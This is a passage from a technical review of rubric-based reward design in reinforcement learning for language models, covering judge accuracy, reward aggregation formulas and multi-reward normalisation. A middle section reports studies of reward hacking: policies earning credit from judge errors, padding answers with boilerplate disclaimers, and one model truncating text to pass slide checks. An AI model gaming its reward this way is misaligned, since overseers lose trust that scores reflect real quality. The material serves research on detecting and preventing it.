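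The choice of training judge also mattered, but as with Skywork, a judge's accuracy on fixed responses did not predict how useful it would be in training. Li and colleagues measured how well several judges agreed with people on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.58, while a 30-billion-parameter one scored 0.74, close to the larger models. Yet the policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge scored only 62.3 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for one trained with gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model.

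The paper's main result is a HealthBench score of 69.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model, above GPT-5's 67.2. The team first used SFT on GPT-5.1's best responses, chosen using the rubrics, and then applied RL separately in each domain, so the score is from a model specialized in medicine. The training judge was gpt-oss-120B. The main text does not say which model graded the medical tests, so it is unclear how independent the grading was from the training judge.

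GPQA-Diamond is again the more trustworthy check because its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. RL on the science rubrics, without the SFT stage, raised the base model's accuracy from 38.8% to 58.4%. Alibaba's finished version of the model scores 51.1% when it answers without extended reasoning. RL with rubric rewards can therefore improve a model's accuracy on science questions.

Creative writing benefited less. On that benchmark, RL alone brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 62.9, below both SFT alone (66.9) and Alibaba's finished model (64.6). This result is an exception to the paper's claim that RL outperformed SFT across all domains. SFT followed by RL reached 70.4, so the rubrics still helped, but they seem to work better on a model that has already seen good examples.

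### Turning verdicts into one number

In the bicarbonate example, a weighted sum gave the same reward to a correct dose without reasons and a wrong dose with good reasons. Two studies from late 2026 replace the weighted sum.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. An examiner can learn more about a student from the pattern of right and wrong answers than from the total. Their model assumes that each response has a hidden quality $z$ and that the probability of meeting criterion $j$ is

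$$P_j = \Phi\left(a_j (z - b_j)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a zero-centered normal prior on quality.

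Take three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and let the initial distribution have a variance of 1. These are the rewards for four patterns of verdicts:

| Easy | Medium | Hard | Share met | Estimated quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met | Met | Missed | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Missed | Met | Met | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Missed | Missed | Met | 0.33 | −0.25 |
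| Met | Missed | Missed | 0.33 | −0.34 |

Among responses that meet two criteria, the one that misses the easy criterion gets the lower reward. Among those that meet only one, the response that meets the hard criterion gets the higher reward. Fixed weights could not produce this order, because the first two rows require the easy criterion to have a larger weight than the hard one, and the last two require the opposite.

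The method ignores the importance that the rubric's author assigned to each criterion, so stating the right dose and mentioning the severity of the acidosis would count the same if they were equally difficult and equally revealing. The model also assumes that all criteria reflect a single underlying quality. That seems reasonable for a factual explanation but less so for a condolence letter, where brevity and warmth may conflict. The paper suggests modeling several separate qualities as an extension for rubrics with such trade-offs.

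Yazdani and colleagues compared their reward with the weighted sum on four datasets, keeping the rest of GRPO unchanged. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, responses met 75.1% of criteria on average with their reward and 73.4% with the weighted sum. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on the medical and science criteria that the starting model usually failed. With two other policies, the average difference was −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, and the reported uncertainty excludes variation between runs, so the evidence that their reward produces better answers is weak. GPT-5.5 judged the responses during training, and the main text mentions no separate judge for the tests, which also count the criteria a response meets.

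The evidence for saving time is stronger. Between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, so in a plain sum they add the same amount to each score and don't help compare the responses. The new model can estimate in advance which criteria will be most informative. When only the half it selected were judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full rubric with the weighted sum. This halved judging time and shortened each training step on the medical and science data by roughly a quarter.

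*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes both how responses are judged and how criteria are weighted. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair of responses, and each response's win rate is recorded in a table with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. Criteria that clearly separate the current responses get more weight, and those that duplicate others get less. Suppose two of three criteria always produce identical win rates, the third is unrelated to them, and all three vary equally. Their weights from the table are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so the two identical criteria together count as one. The method then blends these weights with the importance that the rubric's author assigned to each criterion.

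The software next constructs an ideal response with the best weighted result found in each column and an opposite one with the worst. If a response lies at distance $D^+$ from the ideal and $D^-$ from the opposite, its reward for quality is

$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

Suppose a judge compares four letters on accuracy and warmth, weighted equally. The first letter has win rates of 1 and 1/3, the second has 2/3 on both, the third has 1/3 and 1, and the fourth loses every comparison. The first three have the same average win rate, but a distance-based score gives the balanced second letter 0.67 and the first and third 0.61.

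Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, each with three to five criteria. Their method uses pairwise win rates instead of a separate score for each response, and it replaces the weighted average with a new calculation. The average score on four benchmarks was 54.8 for ordinary GRPO and 63.0 for the full method. The new calculation alone gave 57.9, and pairwise win rates alone gave 59.8. Both changes seem to help, and the win rates seem to help more.

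This is the least independent test of the group, because the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged both the training and all four benchmarks. Compared with ordinary GRPO, AlpacaEval rose by 21.5 points and Arena-Hard by 8.2, while the other two benchmarks rose by only 1.7 each. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have the judge compare two responses, as it did during training, so a good part of the gain may reflect its particular preferences. Pairwise comparison also requires 112 verdicts per prompt (28 pairs from eight responses, each judged on four criteria), compared with 32 when the judge scores each response separately. Asking for all four verdicts on a pair at once reduced the number of requests to 28 and still gave an average of 62.2.

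Both studies also tested POW3R, a simpler method that keeps the weighted sum but gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ. It scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary weighted sum in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments and 1.8 points lower in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different policies, prompts and judges, any of which could have reversed the result.

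## How models exploit rubrics and judges

The policy learns from a judge's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, whatever formula turns them into a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from wrong verdicts. They also studied what happens when the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, a problem that a more accurate judge can't fix.

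### Telling real gains from exploited ones

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120B. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper, and Gunjal and colleagues had also used it as a judge in training.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The panel had no influence on training. On responses from the untrained policy, gpt-oss-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

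Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria between two checkpoints. If the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The estimate is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if the panel disagrees about it.

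| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that exploitation is growing, because the share of false credits also rises when there are fewer genuine gains. But the policy eventually got worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. The drop is about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120B peaked at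 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Larger policies were no less prone to this. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate of 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results assume that the panel is right, so the team compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, gpt-oss-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts' verdicts therefore confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge. But gpt-oss-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of its remaining 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The experts judged responses from older GPT-4 models, and no human rated the trained policies.

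Researchers can avoid relying on a stronger judge by planting a known bias in the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment that lets them see when a policy starts to exploit such a bias. However, the planted biases are artificial, whereas in ordinary training several subtle ones can act together.

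### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The three main types were about equally common, and the bicarbonate question from Gunjal and colleagues' work can illustrate them:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for the dose and the period over which to give it. The response gives only the dose.
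- **Implied content (35%).** The criterion asks for an explanation of why a partial correction is safer. The response recommends a partial correction without explaining it, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion asks for about 150 milliequivalents. The response recommends "a cautious initial dose", which is on the right topic but isn't an answer.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The team concludes that rubric checking in general has these weaknesses. Splitting compound criteria should remove many of the errors of the first type, but instructing rubric writers to do so evidently isn't enough, since RubricHub's method already tells them to test one thing at a time.

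### What the rubric leaves out

To look for omissions, the team compared the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120B with the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
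| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. The rubrics did little to discourage this, because criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The rise was steepest for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can meet those criteria by adding much the same sentence to every answer.

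The comparison probably overstates the harm. Judges working without a rubric were told to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model. On HealthBench's questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The team says this smaller effect is consistent with HealthBench's better balance of criteria, but that can't explain the ratings, because the judges saw no rubric and the policy had trained on other rubrics. A likelier reason seems to be that its answers to those questions had grown by a factor of only 1.7, much less than in the first comparison.

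Using gpt-oss-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judge errors therefore seem to cause much of the drop, and omissions could explain the rest. The evidence on omissions is correlational, and each configuration was run only once.

One remedy is to add criteria that penalize mistakes. Li and colleagues found that such penalties lowered their HealthBench score, but that isn't conclusive. About three quarters of HealthBench's own weight rewards answers for what they include, so a policy could lose points there while giving better advice. Kimi K2's prescriptive rubrics and Rubicon's veto on flattery are criteria of this kind, but they target habits that the developers had already noticed, and nobody can list every false statement that a long answer might contain.

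### Why mistakes about the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from judges ranking the very best responses wrongly. They analyse the standard objective, in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. The optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales, so the weight on a response grows exponentially with its reward.

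Suppose the judge ranks the original policy's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the response that the judge places at $u$. After training, the average true rank is

$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

This is also the chance that the trained policy beats a random response from the original one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth of responses that the judge scores highest receives 63% of the probability, and the half it scores lowest receives under 1%. Training moves the policy further when $\beta$ is smaller. The table applies the formula to a perfect judge and to judges that reverse the order within one half of the responses.

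| $\beta$ | Perfect judge | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

All three judges look similar under light training. With more training, the judge that ranks the best half of responses in reverse order makes true quality peak and then fall, even as its reward keeps rising. Errors in the worst half hardly matter, because the trained policy almost never writes those responses. The formula assumes that training reaches its ideal result and that the judge never gives two responses the same score, but real rubrics often produce ties, the practical problem the team addresses.

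In one method, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. Responses from other models are scored with this rubric, and GPT-4.1 revises it to separate the top two. The process then repeats with the new rubric. For example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then adds several criteria, including one for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and the answers now score 25 and 22 out of 27.

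The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. The win rates below are against Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The last column shows, for a separate test, how often the rubric picked the better of two strong responses, with ties counted as errors:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Better response picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
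| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Revised with four such pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Revised with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Better and more varied examples helped. Without revision, the rubric produced a lower win rate than the 26.8% from a scalar reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences.

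In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained with the first rubric, or with one revised only once, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeatedly revising the rubric using varied responses delayed this over-optimisation until late in training but did not prevent it. The paper shows the delay in charts but doesn't give its length in steps.

Before training starts, the method requires up to 16 responses from leading models for each prompt and several rounds of rewriting. No human evaluators confirmed the benefit. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, a deliberate choice to keep the two standards the same, and a model also graded HealthBench. The new criteria in the blood-clot example mostly reward more content, so they could encourage the overlong answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

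### A decline without a rising reward

Scores can fall late in training without the model exploiting the rubric or judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 prompts with detailed instructions and expert-curated criteria, using Gemini-3-Flash to supply the reward. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

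This looks more like unstable training than reward hacking, because the reward from the policy's own judge fell on the training prompts as well as the validation prompts. The policy's outputs also became less varied in the later passes, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

At step 25, validation responses were a third shorter than at the start, averaging 733 tokens instead of 1,097, so the policy didn't raise its score by padding its answers. It could still have exploited the judge in other ways, such as earning credit for partly met criteria. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from both models, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, and the difference could easily be chance. Some of the original gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, but this check changed the responses as well as the judge, so it can't isolate the judge's effect. The team also chose step 25 because it had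 the best validation score, which tends to inflate the result.

### Revising the rubric during training

People writing a rubric in advance can't anticipate every habit that a policy will pick up. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric as training proceeds. One model analyses each rollout for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the criteria that might encourage it. Another summarises the analyses, looks up similar problems from earlier in the run, and edits the rubric. For example, it might add a criterion against flattery if responses have started to open with it, and it can make a criterion stricter if nearly every response meets it.

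The system edits the rubric in the background and never scores with a rubric more than one version old. But it generates a written analysis of every rollout as well as making the usual scoring call, which at least doubles the number of judging calls.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for up to 400 steps. Compared with RubricHub's fixed rubrics, the best revised rubrics raised HealthBench from 33.0 to 36.0, WritingBench from 56.9 to 60.4, GPQA-Diamond from 38.8 to 41.6 and IFEval from 79.8 to 81.9. GPQA-Diamond and IFEval don't depend on a judge, so the improvement isn't confined to scores given by a judge. But the reported uncertainty comes from testing the same checkpoint repeatedly, which leaves out variation between training runs. The benchmark scores also involve no human ratings and don't show whether exploitation fell. The exploitation rate would measure that more directly.

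Other methods make simpler changes to the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising for the same list. It measures success by how much higher the training judge scores the policy than a stronger judge does. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

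### Pairwise comparison and programmed checks

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba replace the fixed list with criteria written for each pair of responses. The judge in their system, OpenRS, identifies how two responses differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. It writes the criteria by following a fixed set of general principles, called a meta-rubric, which also specifies the failures it must never excuse. The weighted average of the scores, $s$, is one response's advantage over the other.

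Programs supply a second part of the reward by checking requirements such as length and format:

$$R = s + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c$$

Here $\phi_c$ is +1 if the response passes check $c$ and −1 if it fails. Suppose the moving but overlong letter to Maria scores 1.2 on quality and the warm 110-word letter scores 0.8. If $\gamma$ is 1, their rewards are 0.2 and 1.8, so the shorter letter wins. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, both letters get 1.0. Checks that merely add to the reward protect against a violation only when their weight is large enough to overcome the difference in quality.

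To save computation, OpenRS compares each response with one randomly chosen member of its group. For 16 responses, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each comparison still requires a large judge to write new criteria, which takes far more computation than scoring a response with a small scalar model. Because the criteria are based on differences between responses, the judge can also miss a fault that all the responses share.

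This study relies more on human judgments than the other studies of remedies do. The team refined the meta-rubric on about 2,000 pairs with human preferences, then tested it on public preferences from Chinese-language conversations. The refined version matched 82.3% of people's choices, compared with 74.6% for the original. But the test measures only how often the judge agrees with people about fixed pairs, and such accuracy can predict training results poorly, as it did for the Skywork reward model.

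In RL, the team kept the policy and data the same and replaced only a scalar reward model with OpenRS. The average over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3. Almost three quarters of the gain came from Judgemark, which tests judging rather than writing. IFEval rose by 0.7 points, and EQ-Bench fell by 1.0. These results don't show whether OpenRS reduced exploitation or how much the programmed checks contributed.

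Such programmatic checks take almost no compute, but they only suit some criteria. A program can count the symptoms in a list, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph explains why a partial correction is safer. It also can't easily check specific assertions of fact, which made up about half of the rubric weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data. A policy can also exploit a program, as GLM-5 did when it cut off text so that its slides would pass the program's measurements.

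### Stopping before the decline

The easiest remedy is to stop training early enough. DeepSeek did this by limiting R1's training with preference rewards to 400 steps, but the right limit depends on the judge and can't be determined from the training reward. In both of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was highest at or near the end, long after the panel's reward had peaked.

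They propose a signal that needs no stronger judge. The untrained medical model already earned 0.75 from the panel when it could read the rubric before answering, about twice what training ever achieved without showing it the rubric. The team therefore has the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measures how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average over tokens of } \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \text{rubric}, y_{<t})}$$

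If a token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, it contributes −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.40, the contribution rises to −0.22. A value closer to zero means the policy has learned more of the rubric's criteria. The team takes a plateau in $\Delta$ as a sign that real progress has ended.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The improvement is small, but each measurement of $\Delta$ requires only ten policy responses to each of 300 prompts and no outside judge. Human evaluators didn't test whether the chosen checkpoint gives better answers.

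The signal also can't detect what the rubric omits, because it measures progress toward what the rubric asks for. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120B, $\Delta$ kept improving up to the final checkpoint, but the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

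## LongCat-Flash: combining correctness, rubric and preference scores in one update

A developer may want to score the same response on whether it is correct, meets a rubric, would please people and is short enough. But the update needs a single advantage for each response, and the order of the arithmetic can change which response gets the highest one. Meituan had to combine six kinds of score when it trained its language model LongCat-Flash. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's solution, RDPO.

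### Adding first or normalising first

Suppose a parent asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, in words an eight-year-old would enjoy. The policy writes four responses. A comparison with the known answer (about eight minutes) gives each one 1 or 0 for correctness, and a scalar reward model gives it a preference score:

| Response | Correctness | Preference | Sum | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
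| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and friendly | 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.22 | +1.00 |
| Correct but dry | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.09 | −0.18 |
| Wrong but delightful | 0 | 6 | 6 | +1.53 | +0.57 |
| Wrong and dull | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.65 | −1.39 |

Adding the scores before applying GRPO's usual formula gives the wrong answer with the high preference score the largest advantage by a wide margin. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 2.55, compared with 0.5 for the correctness scores, so preference counts about five times as much, though nobody chose that weight. R1 also summed its rewards, but it mostly avoided this conflict by using correctness and preference rewards on different prompts.

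Normalising the rewards separately gives them equal weight. Correctness becomes +1, +1, −1 and −1, while preference becomes 0, −1.18, +1.57 and −0.39. The correct and friendly answer now has the highest total. But the delightful wrong answer still has a positive advantage and scores higher than the dry correct one, because equal weighting doesn't make correctness a requirement.

### NVIDIA's GDPO

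Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this second order of operations. For $n$ rewards, the advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, as in GRPO, and $w_k$ is an optional weight. A final normalisation across the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. It doesn't change the ranking within a group.

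The NVIDIA team favors GDPO because GRPO loses information about the rewards. For example, two responses might be scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, with the first response earning neither. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (dividing by the sample standard deviation) whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO doubles the advantages to ±1.41 when the second earns both.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 don't divide by the standard deviation, which also distinguishes these two cases. The NVIDIA team tested this approach on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained without this division got the format right 0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. This result comes from one small model and one task.

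With GDPO, the same model also averaged 32.8% accuracy on tool calling, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five training runs, which is unusually careful for this literature. In the mathematics experiments, the team rewarded both correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO kept more responses within the limit than GRPO did in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and level in one, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is slightly too strong.

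None of these experiments used a preference model or a writing task. The closest test of a mixture like the one in the sunlight example comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a run that used GDPO to combine a preference score with a checklist score of 0 or 1 for faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse, while the combined run had reported gains of 10.5% in faithfulness and 3.5% in preference.

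### Outside tests of separate normalisation

Several teams have confirmed the underlying problem. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already shown that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and reported good results from a similar correction in translation and instruction following. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with two rewards that need no answer key: agreement among the sampled answers and the policy's confidence in its own output. Adding the rewards before normalising lowered accuracy, and confidence influenced the update about ten times as much as agreement. Normalising them separately worked better, but without another safeguard the policy still degenerated around step 240.

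Later results give less support for the size of GDPO's benefit. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison with the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO beat GRPO with the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lost with the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%).

He and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from rewards the policy has nearly mastered. In a GRPO run on this task, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the policy was still learning the format. After that, differences in the correctness reward are mostly noise, and GDPO makes them count as much as real differences in format because it divides them by their small standard deviation. The essays rated 0.50 and 0.52 had the same problem, but here the noise also competes with a useful signal. Their remedy gives less weight to rewards that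 vary little relative to their average. With it, GDPO scored 34.0% and 36.6%, so the correction helped the larger model more.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training logs, is more negative. It lists four attempts with GDPO variants, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all the failures were due to the idea itself. It recommends keeping correctness dominant and counting the other rewards only when a response is correct.

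### What gating changes

That advice describes gating. In its simplest form, the preference score counts only if the answer is correct, and becomes zero otherwise. This fails on the raw scores in the sunlight example, where the totals are 3, 0, 0 and 0. The dry correct answer's preference score of −1 cancels its point for correctness, leaving it level with the two wrong answers.

A zero works as a penalty only if no score can be lower. Suppose the developer first rescales preference scores from between −10 and 10 to between 0 and 1. The four preference scores become 0.60, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.55. With the gate, the totals are 1.60, 1.45, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives advantages of +1.10, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. Both correct answers become more likely, the friendly one slightly more so, and the charming wrong answer gains nothing from its high preference score.

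The rescaling alone would also have put both correct answers ahead here, with totals of 1.60 and 1.45 against 0.80 and 0.55. But the more appealing wrong answer would still have earned more than the dull one. The gate removes that incentive, but it also means the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. GDPO would learn from such a group, but it would make the most appealing wrong answer more likely.

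NVIDIA's experiments include a good test of gating. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for both correctness and brevity, the model went for brevity first because it was easier. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The team then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
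| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating improved accuracy with both algorithms, but only gating combined with GDPO beat the starting model. Gating and GDPO therefore seem to solve different problems, with gating setting the priority among rewards and GDPO's separate normalisation keeping them on comparable scales.

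Another mathematics study, *H²R* (2026), supports this. It describes a reward for how good the reasoning appears, and 34.2% of incorrect responses scored highly on it. Removing the gate lowered accuracy, although the paper's figures for the drop are not quite consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a smoother alternative to a hard gate, in which the reward shrinks sharply as the score for a basic requirement, such as factual consistency, approaches zero.

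### The rewards for LongCat-Flash

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on four kinds of task in one run, each with its own set of rewards:

| Task | Rewards |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer, length |
| Programming | Working code, length |
| Instruction following | Rule-based check of explicit constraints, rubric |
| General writing | Rubric, preference score, length |

Correctness and preference scores therefore contribute to the same update but never apply to the same prompt. The clash in the sunlight example can arise only in writing, where a rubric replaces the correctness score. A generative reward model checks each response against the rubric's criteria. If the response fails any criterion marked essential, its rubric reward is zero, similar to Rubicon's veto. A separate reward model supplies the preference score, which Meituan rescales to between 0 and 1.

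The length reward compares each response's length with the average length of the base model's successful responses to the same prompt. Shorter responses get a reward of 1. For longer responses, the reward falls slowly at first and then faster as length increases.

Meituan also uses gates, which cap one score when another is low. If the rubric reward for a piece of writing is below 0.5, the preference score can't exceed the rubric reward, so a response with a rubric reward of 0.3 and a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.3 for both. A similar gate limits the length reward when the main score is low, so the policy isn't rewarded for short, useless answers.

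### Uneven distributions and overlapping rewards

RDPO starts from GDPO and changes two steps. Bai and colleagues object that standard deviations work poorly when a group contains many ties or one extreme score. If only one response in a group is above average, it always receives half of the total absolute advantage, and the others share the rest.

RDPO's replacement, magnitude-aware quantile normalisation, sorts the scores for one reward and compresses the gaps between neighbours:

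$$g_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta \, \sigma}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the spread of the middle half of the scores in the whole batch, and $\beta$ sets the amount of compression. The software then places the responses between 0 and 1, spaced in proportion to these gaps, and converts each position $u_j$ to an advantage $A_j = \Phi^{-1}(u_j)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

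In the sunlight example, the sorted preference scores are −1, 1, 2 and 6, with gaps of 2, 1 and 4. If $\beta\sigma$ is 1, the compressed gaps are 1.10, 0.69 and 1.61, so the largest is 2.3 times the smallest instead of 4 times. The report doesn't specify the first and last positions. If they are 0.125 and 0.875, the preference advantages are −1.15, −0.34, +0.05 and +1.15, and the correctness advantages are ±1.15. Adding them gives +1.20 for the friendly correct answer, 0 for the dry correct one, 0 for the delightful wrong one and −1.49 for the dull wrong one. The delightful wrong answer no longer scores higher than the dry correct one, but it still ties with it.

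Evening out the advantages may also have a cost, because it reduces the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

The second change deals with rewards that overlap. If the preference model likes whatever satisfies the rubric, adding the two scores counts some of the same quality twice. RDPO keeps a running estimate $\Sigma$ of how the rewards vary together, and from the sixth training step applies a transformation known as Mahalanobis whitening:

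$$W = \Sigma^{-1/2} A, \qquad A_{\text{total}} = \sum_k W_k$$

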